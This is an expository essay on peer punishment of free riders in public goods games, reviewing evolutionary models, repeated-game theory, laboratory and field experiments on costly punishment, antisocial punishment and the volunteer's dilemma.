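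García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show that the outcome depends heavily on whether loners can punish and be punished. If they can't, nine strategies remain, including defectors who punish contributors, and cooperation is as common as in the original model when people closely copy whoever is successful. García and Traulsen give the example of a group hunt, where someone who stays away probably can't tell who contributed and so has no basis for punishing anyone. Rand and Nowak's assumption is more plausible in a village where everyone knows everyone's business.

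The income from staying out also has to be in the right range. When Shin and colleagues added loners to the model with competing groups, cooperation rose only in groups of 80 or more, and only if a loner received between 0.8 and 1.0, compared with 1.3 for a contributor in a fully cooperative group. When loners received 1.05, cooperation dropped sharply because the project lost too many participants. In groups of 60 or fewer, the option to stay out tended to reduce cooperation, whatever loners received. Some projects also don't allow people to stay out. Hauert and colleagues give the example of preserving the climate, where they expect widespread defection.

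### Withholding help

Punishers would have an advantage over non-punishers if imposing a sanction saved them money. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) links a public good to mutual aid. Members first decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Then, in each period, one randomly chosen member needs help, which all the others can give. Under indirect reciprocity, people keep their good reputation by helping others who have one. Members who follow the strategy called Shunner contribute to the project, help those in good standing and refuse to help the rest. Anyone who did not contribute is in bad standing for life.

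Suppose Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan play the public goods game once and then help one another for ten periods on average. Helping costs 2 tokens and gives the person in need 6, so that person receives 18 from the other three. In any period, a member has a one-in-four chance of receiving 18 and a three-in-four chance of paying 2, an average gain of 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. Good standing is therefore worth 30 tokens on average. If Dan withholds his contribution, he gains 12 tokens but loses his good standing, and so the 30.

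When Dan needs help, Ann punishes him by refusing and keeps her 2 tokens. If Carol helps him, she ends up 2 tokens poorer than Ann. Carol gained when she left the fining to others, but now she loses by not punishing. Each refusal still leaves the group 4 tokens worse off, because the help would have been worth that much more than it cost.

The general condition for shunners to keep defectors out is

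$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e}{1-w}\,(b-c)(1-we) > C,$$

where $n$ is the size of the group, $w$ the chance that another period follows, $e$ the chance of failing to help by mistake, $b$ the value of help, $c$ its cost, and $C$ the net cost of contributing to the project. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, with 100 members and 20 periods on average, the left-hand side comes to about 17.9 and $C$ is 5.

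Occasional mistakes make this arrangement more stable, but they put punishers at a disadvantage when punishing uses up their own resources. If nobody made mistakes, shunners and indiscriminate helpers would earn the same. When a member fails to help by mistake, she falls into bad standing until she next helps someone, and in the meantime shunners keep the resources they would have spent helping her.

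This works only if members agree about who is in bad standing. Suppose Ben wrongly believes Dan contributed. When Ann refuses Dan, Ben thinks she has refused a member in good standing, and he may refuse her when her own turn comes. Ann gains 2 tokens by refusing Dan but loses 6 if Ben refuses her, so refusing Dan leaves her worse off on average if the chance of Ben's refusal is above one in three. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that everyone knows everyone's history, and they did not analyze such disagreements because the mathematics became intractable. Keeping track of reputations also takes effort, which each member can leave to others.

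Some communities have come close to a system in which punishing a cheat does not damage the punisher's reputation. The economic historian Avner Greif described a coalition of eleventh-century Mediterranean merchants who agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. An agent who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat himself.

Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project and then give no aid. In his simplified version, cooperation breaks down when such people appear. But under Panchanathan and Boyd's own rules, a member who refuses to help someone in good standing loses her own good standing. In the four-player example, someone who never helped would receive aid only until her first refusal. That aid is worth about 6 tokens on average, compared with 30 for a member who keeps helping.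 The objection seems stronger where refusals are hard to observe.

How shunning begins is harder to explain. In a population that practices mutual aid but ignores contributions to projects, a lone shunner refuses to help nearly everybody. The others see only that she won't help people in good standing, so they refuse to help her too. Like moralistic punishment, shunning can uphold a useless rule. It also does little to deter a rule-breaker who seldom needs help.

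### Making the shirker the next target

Economists who study repeated games assume that players are rational and expect to meet again. They treat failing to punish as another offense under the same rule. This technically punishes non-punishers, but it doesn't require a separate metanorm or ever-smaller fines.

Suppose the four players keep a rota. When someone withholds 20 tokens, the player on duty must pay 5 tokens to fine him 15, which more than cancels his gain of 12. If she doesn't, the next player on the rota must fine her 15 in the following round, and so on. Let $\delta$ be the probability that there is another round. Skipping her duty saves her 5 tokens now and costs her 15 with probability $\delta$, so she does it if

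$$15\,\delta > 5, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

More generally, $\delta$ must exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is again the fine that a fee of 1 buys. The same condition covers the player who should fine Dan, the player who should fine her for not doing so, and everyone after that, because the fee and the fine are the same each time. It is not demanding, since a game with $\delta = 1/3$ lasts only a round and a half on average. (If players also care less about later tokens than about present ones, $\delta$ includes that discount.)

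Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that, among sufficiently patient players, threats of future punishment can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on him. Dilip Abreu showed in 1988 that one punishment plan for each player is enough. A player who departs from the original agreement, or from somebody else's punishment, triggers the plan for punishing him.

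The players must not know which round is the last. If they do, nobody will pay for a fine in that round, because there is no later round in which to punish those who don't. Skipping a fine in the round before then becomes safe too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The others also have to notice when someone skips a punishment. If they notice with probability $q$, the condition becomes $\delta q > 1/r$. With $r = 3$ and $q = 1/2$, $\delta$ must be above two-thirds. With the same $r$, no amount of patience is enough if they notice a third of skipped punishments or fewer.

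Finally, everyone has to have the same expectations about who should punish whom. If Ben thinks that Ann let Dan off because Dan was ill, and Carol thinks that Ann shirked, they disagree about whether Ben should now fine Ann. A group in which nobody contributes or punishes is also stable, as in Henrich and Boyd's model. The theorems show which outcomes a group could sustain, but not which one it will settle on.

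Michihiro Kandori extended the theory in 1992 to communities whose members keep changing partners. Cooperation can last if each person carries a label that shows partners whether he is in good standing. Kandori also considered people who know only what has happened to them. People who are cheated can respond by cheating whomever they meet next, who then do the same, and the fear of starting this chain may keep people honest. But the chain hurts mostly innocent people, and a single mistake can start it.

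These equilibria are less secure if players copy one another instead of calculating. García and Traulsen simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here too, players who always cooperated could by chance replace those who retaliated against defection, and then defectors could invade.

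### What newer models change

Several newer models suggest that peer punishment may not have to be very costly. The agents in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* punish only some of the free riding they see. An agent remembers who punished it, and from then on it contributes whenever one of those punishers is in its group. In a typical setting, contributing costs 1 and gives every member 0.8. Punishing also costs 1 and takes 0.9 from the offender. The punisher recovers this cost if the offender contributes twice when it otherwise would not have.

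In groups of 20, agents evolved to punish about 10% of free riding, and at least 90% of decisions were cooperative. A low rate is enough because only one group member needs to punish the offender. In a group of 25, if each of the others has a 10% chance of punishing, at least one will do so about nine times out of ten. When the researchers erased the agents' memories, so that a fine could not lead anyone to cooperate in the future, punishment almost disappeared. The simulation favors punishers in one respect, since a single fine permanently makes the offender cooperate when that punisher is present. It also doesn't allow agents to punish contributors, so it doesn't resolve Rand and Nowak's objection.

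Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, lets contributors pay into a fund that fines defectors, and defectors pay into one that fines contributors. Punishment of defectors prevailed when both the joint project and the fund gave high returns, whereas a poor return on the project favored punishment of contributors. But neither kind of punishment evolved unless part of each fund went to fining those who had not paid into it, so this model, unlike Hauert and colleagues', needs second-order punishment.

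All these models multiply contributions by a fixed number. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the multiplier vary with how many members contribute and how many punish, as when a project yields a return only if most people join. It assumes weak selection, meaning that people copy one another almost at random, with a slight preference for those who are better off. Of the multipliers, only those for groups made up entirely of plain contributors or entirely of punishers then affect how common each type is in the long run.

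If these two multipliers are equal, punishers are always more common than plain contributors. This is also true when the multiplier is fixed, so varying returns can't be the reason. The reason is the assumption that new strategies appear so rarely that the population never contains more than two types at once. Plain contributors and punishers get the same payoff when there are no defectors, and punishers do better than plain contributors when each type faces defectors without the other. Second-order free riding gives an advantage when all three types are present, but that never happens in the model.

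Varying returns do make a difference if a group of punishers is more or less productive than a group of plain contributors. With groups of five, a population of 100, a contribution of 1, a fee of 0.01 and a fine of 0.1, plain contributors overtake punishers once their multiplier is higher by about 0.32. If the multipliers are equal, selection favors punishers once the shared multiplier exceeds about 4.3, where there is still some temptation to withhold a contribution. It favors plain contributors only above about 5.2, where a token contributed to a full group of five returns more than a token to the contributor, which removes the temptation.

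Assuming weak selection can reverse a result. With the numbers from Hauert and colleagues' compulsory game, Wang and colleagues' formula makes punishers more common than defectors. Hauert and colleagues, whose players copy success more closely, found almost only defectors. A lone punisher among defectors loses heavily, so her strategy can spread only if payoffs have little influence on whom people copy.

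## What people do when they can punish free riders

Experimenters can measure how often people punish free riders, which theorists have to assume in their models. They have found that people punish far more than they would if they were purely self-interested, though some group members punish much more than others. They have also found conditions under which punishment does no good or leaves everyone worse off.

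### Fixed groups and changing groups

The experiment that set the pattern took place in Zurich in 1996. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Everyone played ten rounds with fines and ten without. Forty students stayed in the same group throughout, and the other 72 joined a new random group each round. The table gives the average contribution out of 20.

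| | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

If everyone cared only about tokens and knew that the others did too, every figure in the table would be zero. The last round is the most striking because no rounds follow in which a fine could change anyone's behavior. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of the players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with fines, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without them.

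Much of the effect came from the threat of fines. In the sessions that began without fines, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed fines, before anyone had imposed one. Being fined also raised contributions. In the fixed groups, players who were fined after holding back some of their tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the changing groups, they did so 78% of the time, by 3.8 tokens.

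Those extra 3.8 tokens went mostly to strangers, but with randomly drawn groups, the same people could meet again. In a session of 24 people, Ann has three chances in 23 of meeting Dan in the next round, so fining him early on could earn her a little back. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions in which no two people met twice. People punished in much the same way, and contributions were not significantly lower.

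Fehr and Gächter used the stricter arrangement for their 2002 experiment, in which 240 students played six rounds with fines and six without. Contributions again rose with fines and fell without them. Sigmund points out in *Punish or perish?* that average income was usually lower in the rounds with fines. Punishers never met an offender again, so they could not gain from any change in that person's behavior, and over six rounds their fines brought little financial benefit to anyone else.

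Fehr and Gächter think anger explains why people punish free riders. They asked 33 people who had not played to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 when the others gave between 14 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, but only 4 if the others had given between 3 and 7. People who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger, with a median of 7 in the first case. These encounters were imagined, but the answers fit the pattern of fines in the game, which grew with the gap between a player's contribution and the others' average. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a later variant in which the experimenters held back feedback until after the last round. The amount of punishment did not differ significantly, which also fits the anger explanation, since players who fined others only to teach them a lesson would have had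 little reason to do so without feedback.

### Who pays the fees

In the 2002 experiment, 84.3% of the players punished at least once in six rounds, 34.3% more than five times and 9.3% more than ten times. Only about 16%, then, were second-order free riders throughout. But the others shared the burden unevenly. Given these counts, the most active third of players must have imposed at least half of all the fines, and the half who punished between one and five times imposed the rest.

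Elster (2005), in a critical review of Fehr's research, credits it with showing that punishment can overcome the second-order free-rider problem. That seems right, though it was overcome because people differed. Those who felt more strongly about free riding, or cared less about their tokens, paid to punish on behalf of the others. Some of the 16% may have had no objection to free riding.

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) first measured how each participant was inclined to behave without any threat of punishment. Some were conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, and some were inclined to contribute nothing whatever others did. Once fines were possible, both types punished people who gave less than they did, and to a similar degree. The free riders also began to contribute, so they were not quite the hypocrites in Heckathorn's theory, who enforce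 a rule while continuing to break it. But the results still support his main point that willingness to contribute and willingness to enforce are separate traits. A group therefore can't identify its second-order free riders by looking for people who would free ride on contributions.

The design of the 1996 sessions also made it easy to share the burden of punishing. Players assigned points, each of which took away 10% of the target's income for the round, and the fee rose faster than the number of points. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and nine cost 25. Suppose Dan has kept his tokens and holds 44, which is 12 more than if he had contributed them. If Ann, Ben and Carol each give him one point, he loses 13.2 tokens and they pay 1 each. If Ann gives him all three points herself, she pays 4.

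Players in the fixed groups imposed, if anything, too many fines, whereas the second-order problem predicts too few. Those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. At that rate, Dan would lose about 30 of his 44 tokens, two and a half times what he gained. Three angry people can easily punish too much when they choose at the same time without knowing what the others will do.

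### The price of a fine and the length of play

Most later experimenters adopted the prices of the 2002 experiment, in which 1 token buys a fine of 3. In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann varied the fine that 1 token buys from 1 to 4. People contributed more when a token bought a larger fine. With the largest fines, nearly everyone contributed nearly everything, and groups earned more than they would have without fines. With the smallest, contributions fell over time, much as they do when nobody can punish, and the fees and fines left the groups poorer.

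The earlier example shows why a weak fine is unattractive. When Dan alone keeps his tokens, he ends with 44 and Ann with 24. If each token she spends on punishment takes one from him, she needs 12 to cancel his gain, which leaves her with 12 and him with 32. He is still 20 ahead, so punishing him gives her no satisfaction if she does it because she resents being the sucker. If each token takes three from him, she spends only 4, and his lead shrinks to 12.

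Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl (2008), in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Maintenance of Cooperation*, varied the fee for punishing and the size of the fine with an unusually broad pool of participants. Cooperation lasted only when a low fee was combined with a large fine. Even then, the fees and fines outweighed the gains from extra cooperation, and participants earned the least where punishment succeeded.

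This may be partly because such games are short. Groups pay for most of their fines at the start and collect the benefits later. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with fines earned about 40% less than groups without. Those with fixed membership were ahead from the fourth round on, and by about 20% in the last. Those with changing membership were ahead only in the last two rounds and finished about 10% ahead.

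In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) had fixed groups of three play either 10 rounds or 50, with or without fines. Over 10 rounds, groups that could fine contributed more but did not earn more. Over 50 rounds, they contributed more and earned more, because after the early rounds people contributed so reliably that they spent almost nothing on fines. This is probably the best evidence that peer punishment can pay for itself. However, the groups were small and stayed together, their members saw every contribution, and nobody could fine someone back for fining them.

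### Revenge

The early experiments all protected the punisher in this way. Fehr and Gächter told players the total penalty they had received but never who had imposed it, and they shuffled the order of the contributions on the screen so that nobody could track another player from round to round. Dan might still punish whoever gave the most, guessing that high contributors had fined him, but he could not deliberately target Ann.

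In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players see who had fined them and pay to retaliate. They retaliated against about a quarter of all fines. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups without fines, where most people free rode.

A quarter may not sound like enough to do this. If Ann pays 4 tokens to fine Dan 12, and there is a one-in-four chance that he answers with a fine of the same size, her expected loss is 4 + 3 = 7 tokens. A single round in which he contributes fully brings her 8, so she should still punish him. But the figure covers only the fines that people dared to impose. Players presumably held back where they thought retaliation most likely, so the risk in those cases may have been much higher than a quarter. (Ann may also dread a feud for reasons that have nothing to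 do with tokens.)

Making fines cheaper will not do much to move a bystander who fears the reply. She needs protection, or company.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran 30-round games with three kinds of groups. Some had no fines, some had standard fines, and some could punish with few restrictions on whom or when, so players could carry grudges from one round to the next. Groups with standard fines earned more than groups without any, as Gächter and colleagues had found in their 50-round games, but this advantage disappeared when fines were unrestricted. People who live together for years generally know who reported or scolded them, so we should not expect the advantage in ordinary life.

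### Fining the generous

Some players also fine people who contributed as much as they did or more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. It was uncommon in Zurich. Fehr and Gächter's participants gave several explanations for it. Some players had made a mistake, some wanted to come out ahead of the others, and some free riders expected cooperators to fine them, so they fined them first. Others were taking blind revenge for a fine in the previous round.

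In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with comparable groups of participants in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Riyadh and Chengdu. When participants could fine each other, the average contribution was 18.0 tokens out of 20 in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. In some cities people fined only low contributors, while in others they fined high contributors just as much. Where this antisocial punishment of high contributors was strong enough, fines did not increase cooperation.

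Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries where the rule of law is weak and people tolerate things like tax and fare dodging. This correlation across 16 places could have more than one explanation. People who don't accept the rule may see the enforcer as a busybody, or they may be used to settling scores themselves because no court will do it for them. Either way, peer punishment seems to work worst where institutions are weak, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will fill the gap they leave.

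In a Czech experiment, *Justine Effect* found that players who contributed far more than the others were fined significantly more often than players slightly above the median, typically by people who gave less. Its preferred explanation is a kind of envy, in which a player punishes others more the less they resemble him, but the data can't show whether it is correct.

The effect of punishment also depends on the structure of the task. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (2015) compared the ordinary game with one in which the smallest contribution determines what everyone receives, using participants from southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Antisocial punishment undermined cooperation in the ordinary game. In the second game, fines raised contributions substantially and players used them less. Perhaps players in the second game have no doubt who a fine is meant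 for, since the lowest contributor is visibly holding everyone back.

### When one fine is not enough

In most of these games, a single determined player can make free riding unprofitable. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, designed a game in which no single player could. Groups of ten students in California sat around a table and played ten rounds. Each student could contribute up to 50 cents per round, and the experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally. Keeping 50 cents instead of contributing it left a player 40 cents better off. Any player could pay a fixed fee to take 10 cents from everyone who had contributed less than an amount she chose, so it took four punishers to cancel the gain.

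Each group was one "generation" in a series. In the first experiment, each group left written advice for the next, and in the second, some members of each group came back to play again. The fee for punishing differed between series but stayed the same within each, except in three series in the second experiment that began or ended with two groups that could punish for free.

| Fee for punishing, in cents | Average number who punished, last three generations |
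|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 |

With a fee of 1 cent, the number of punishers eventually settled almost exactly at the four who were needed. In all four series with that fee, punishment first declined, in two of them to nothing, then recovered over later generations. The group kept up the deterrent with different players punishing from round to round.

Even a 2-cent fee was too much, which is surprising because it bought a fine five times as large. Part of the explanation may be that a fine is useful only if it is the fourth. If a free rider starts contributing, every other member gains 10 cents a round. A selfish player who hopes the free rider will contribute for one round should therefore pay a 1-cent fee if she thinks her fine has more than a 10% chance of being the fourth. The chance must be above 20% for a 2-cent fee and above 50% for a 5-cent fee. This doesn't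 explain why more people punished at 5 cents than at 2, but that difference may not mean much because there were only a few series at each fee.

Communication helped a little. Players could write anonymous messages, which the experimenter read aloud. In the second experiment, one returning player who urged the others to punish had no effect on the newcomers. When two did, the newcomers' rate of punishing rose from 14% to 38%.

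The experiment gives less evidence about whether fines raise contributions. With a fee of 2 cents, contributions stayed fairly high in the later generations although only about one person in ten was punishing, and a fine of 10 cents cannot deter someone who gains 40. Something else, quite possibly the messages, must have kept those groups contributing. Groups with no experience gave about 45 cents out of 50. When punishing was free, people did so much of it that some groups with a fee of 1 cent earned more.

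When punishment requires several people to agree, no one can ruin another player alone, whether by mistake or out of malice. But *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (2017) found that this requirement did not rescue cooperation when players had unreliable information about one another's contributions. Its 252 participants played in groups of six, and in half the sessions they saw one another's contributions with errors.

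### Is peer punishment common outside the laboratory?

In experiments, people who are able to fine one another do so. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, accepts a narrow reading of this evidence, that the experiments measure a psychological disposition, but rejects the wide reading, that they reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in real groups.

Guala criticizes the theory of strong reciprocity, according to which many people cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when they will get nothing back. He agrees that emotions or internalized norms could solve the second-order problem by making people punish without calculating. But he found no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation through costly punishment by individuals. People there gossip, mock, avoid the offender or move away, and when they do something harsher they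 tend to do it together. Historical communities that managed shared resources set up institutions that coordinated punishment and kept the burden on punishers low.

One reply is that the experiments don't only work on students. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents. In one game, a player could refuse a share of a sum of money that seemed too small, which left both sides with nothing. In another, an onlooker could pay to penalize someone who had been stingy to a third person. Every population contained people willing to pay, though how many varied enormously. This addresses the worry about who the participants were but not Guala's objection, since these were still experimenters' games and his narrow reading predicts the result. *More 'Altruistic' Punishment in Larger Societies* (Marlowe et al., 2008) used data from the same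 project and found that onlookers in small societies were less inclined to pay than those in large ones, which, if anything, supports Guala.

*In the Lab and the Field: Punishment Is Rare in Equilibrium*, Gächter's commentary published with Guala's article, makes a better reply. When the threat of punishment works, people seldom have to carry it out. An anthropologist who visited one of the 50-round groups in its fortieth round would see contented contributors and almost no fines, and might conclude that punishment played no part. So the rarity of costly punishment in a peaceful village is little evidence that the threat of it is unimportant. But people do break rules in small societies, and anthropologists have watched what follows. If individuals were willing to bear a real cost to punish, anthropologists should have seen them do it on those occasions.

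The Turkana come closest to a counterexample. Men who desert a raid face fines and beatings, which are surely costly for someone to impose. But the community imposes them together, after agreeing on what the man did. The case fits the claim by defenders of strong reciprocity that ordinary people punish without a state, and it also fits Guala's expectation that such punishment is coordinated. This suggests that the two sides disagree more about whether people punish alone than about whether they punish at all.

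Field experiments can test that directly by staging a violation in front of people who don't know they are being studied. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm Enforcement in the City*, ran theirs in the main subway station in Athens. Their actors either dropped litter or blocked the side of the escalator left free for people in a hurry. So many passengers use the station that nobody could expect to gain from correcting a stranger's behavior.

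Some people did confront the violators, which counts against the strongest version of Guala's claim, but they were a small minority. People were much less likely to object to littering than to a blocked escalator, although the rule against littering was better known. A blocked escalator delays the person behind, who is the obvious one to object, whereas litter harms everyone slightly and gives no one in a crowd a particular reason to speak up. Athens had the lowest contributions in Herrmann and colleagues' study, so its passengers may be unusually reluctant to confront violators, though contributions there were low both because people punished the wrong players and because they punished free riders too little.

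Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach (2014) took the method to Germany in *Direct and Indirect Punishment among Strangers in the Field*. This time some bystanders could also punish a violator indirectly, by not helping him when he needed it. Strangers used both kinds of punishment, but fewer confronted the violator when they could withhold help instead. They preferred the sanction that required no sacrifice, as Panchanathan and Boyd's theory of shunning would predict. Other strangers did not reward those who had spoken up, which matches Kiyonari and Barclay's laboratory findings.

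Fear seems to be part of the explanation. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a later experiment in which people worried more about retaliation when the violation was worse.

Guala is therefore wrong if he means that people never correct a stranger at their own expense, but largely right that such corrections are too rare to sustain cooperation in the way the laboratory results seemed to suggest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the passengers, because a dropped cup does a bystander almost no harm, while Dan's free riding costs each of the others 8 tokens out of 32. A laboratory player also has nothing to do but look at a list of contributions and enter fines, whereas a commuter has to notice the offense, decide that it is hers to deal with, and miss her train.

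## When one punisher is enough, and when punishing pays

Much enforcement takes only one person: one objection to a dropped cup is enough, one phone call brings the police, and one report to the fisheries office gets a boat inspected. A second call takes effort but adds nothing. When one punisher is enough, the problem changes for Ann, Ben and Carol, because each would gladly fine Dan if they were sure that the other two wouldn't.

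The sociologist Diekmann (1985) modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. He connected it with diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's term for a bystander being less inclined to help when others could help instead.

### Why more punishers can mean less punishment

Suppose $n$ people can each punish an offender at a cost of $c$. If at least one of them does, each of the $n$ gains $b$, which is larger than $c$. In the four-player game, any of the three contributors can pay 4 tokens to cancel Dan's gain, and each contributor gains 8 if Dan then contributes for one round. So $n$ is 3 and $c/b$ is one half.

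The best outcome is for exactly one person to punish, but people who can't talk to each other have no way of settling who. If they are all alike and choose at the same moment, theorists expect each to punish with the same probability. Ann will leave her choice to chance only if punishing and waiting are worth the same to her. Punishing gives her $b - c$ for certain. Waiting gives her $b$, unless the other $n-1$ people all wait too. If each of them holds back with probability $h$, the two are equal when

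$$b - c = b\,(1 - h^{\,n-1}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}.$$

The offender escapes if all $n$ hold back, which happens with probability

$$h^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{n}{n-1}}.$$

| Potential punishers | Chance that each one acts, $c/b$ = 50% | Chance that nobody acts, $c/b$ = 50% | Chance that nobody acts, $c/b$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.3% |
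| 3 | 29% | 35% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 2% | 49% | 4.5% |

Dan is more likely to escape punishment with thirty potential punishers than with three. Ann is indifferent between punishing him and holding back only when the chance that everyone else holds back equals $c/b$, whatever the size of the group. Dan escapes if Ann holds back too, and she is more likely to do so in a larger group.

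Diekmann noted that each player ends up with $b - c$ on average, here 4 tokens. Ann could get the same amount by paying the fee herself every time, so she gains nothing on average from having Ben and Carol in the group.

But $c/b$ is also a ceiling. If one fine keeps Dan honest for ten rounds, $b$ is 80 tokens, and even an enormous crowd would let him off no more than 5% of the time. The paradox should worry us only where punishing uses up a large part of what the punisher stands to gain. (The formula also holds $b$ fixed as the group grows. In the game with forty players each person's gain shrinks, which is a separate reason for large groups to do badly.)

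### Large groups do better than the formula

In laboratory versions of the game, people volunteer less often in larger groups, but Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that outcomes without a volunteer became rarer as groups grew. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* fits a model to their data that puts the volunteering rate at 67% in pairs and 20% in groups of twelve. The equilibrium rate for twelve is 12%. Raising the rate from 12% to 20% would cut the share of groups of twelve with no volunteer from about 22% to about 7%.

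Goeree and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to noise. People usually pick the option that is better for them, but not always, and in a group of twelve, one person volunteering by mistake is enough.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested much bigger groups, with 648 participants who each made one decision. A volunteer paid 5 euros to secure 10 euros for everyone in the group, including herself. In groups of three, 31% volunteered and 67% of groups got the money, almost exactly as the formula predicts. In a group of 103, the formula predicts that fewer than 1% will volunteer, but 21% did. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, even when volunteering cost 8 euros. With only six groups of 15 at each price and one of each larger size, this is weak evidence about how often big groups fail, but the individual rates are hard to reconcile with the theory.

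The large groups wasted money instead. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid for something that needed only one person to pay. When the volunteers are punishers, the extra punishment may also cost the offender money, as it did the over-fined free riders in Zurich.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, since some people want the job. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told participants that one member of their group had missed out on a 10-dollar bonus and that any of the others could give up part of theirs to help. They had 30 seconds to volunteer, and the first volunteer paid. Those who would help only as a last resort should have waited until the end. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the price and on whether the group would learn who had paid.

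When one punisher is enough, a large group needs only a few such people. If 15% of potential punishers are eager, the chance that a group has none is 61% with three people and less than 1% with thirty. They help much less when many people must act together: if ten punishers out of thirty are needed, there will be enough eager ones only about 1% of the time. These people were also volunteering to be kind, and wanting to help doesn't imply wanting to punish. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) found that the most common strategy among 2,010 British and American adults was never to punish.

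People also have more time to hesitate outside the laboratory. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find one investor. About 84% succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those cases someone invested only at the last moment. Larger groups seem to help here too. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade (2021) let bystanders choose when to help. Each bystander was slower and less likely to help in a larger group, but the person in need got help sooner and more often.

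The best evidence from the street comes from *Would I be Helped?*, in which Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of 16 bystanders. Somebody stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each extra bystander multiplied the odds of this by 1.1. The conflicts range from heated arguments to serious violence, and pulling two men apart isn't the same as penalizing one of them. Still, if crowds worked as the formula says, extra bystanders should have lowered the odds that anyone stepped in.

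### Leaving it to the strongest

The formula assumes that the potential punishers are identical. If Ann would lose less by punishing than the others would, and everybody knows it, she is the obvious candidate to punish.

In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, however, the strongest person punishes least. Ann gains more by acting, so she is willing to wait only if the others are more likely to act. People don't behave this way. *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) found that groups left the punishing to the member for whom it cost least, without discussing it.

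Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, then asked whether this depended on the strongest member making a profit. In groups of four, one person could steal half of what each of the others had. A single payment from any victim would get everyone's money back. In some groups the payment was less than a victim's own loss, which makes a volunteer's dilemma. In others it was more, so a selfish victim would never pay, which is known as a missing hero dilemma. For each dilemma, some groups had equal costs and others had one member who paid slightly less. In the second half of the experiment, a punished thief also suffered a penalty. The groups changed after every round.

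| Does a lone punisher gain? | Costs of punishing | Thefts punished by someone | Thefts punished by exactly one person | Theft rate with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Equal | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Yes | One member pays less | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| No | Equal | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| No | One member pays less | 60% | 53% | 41% |

In the last row, the strongest member lost money by punishing, yet the groups still relied on her. A small discount can't have made punishing attractive to a selfish person if it still lost her money. People who were already half inclined to punish seem to have used the discount to decide which of them should do it. That makes the discount a remedy for confusion about who should act at least as much as for free riding.

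Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, compared groups of two and five victims. When punishing cost every victim the same, the share who punished fell from 47% in groups of two to 24% in groups of five, though the chance that somebody punished didn't fall significantly. When one victim was stronger, that victim punished 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five. In an exploratory analysis of the last five of the first fifteen rounds, the figures were 90% and 84%, a gap small enough to be chance. The larger groups apparently needed time to notice who the obvious candidate was, even though this was in the instructions. The paper also cites a field experiment in which students were less likely to help someone they heard fall from a ladder if another person was present, whereas trained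 nurses helped just as often.

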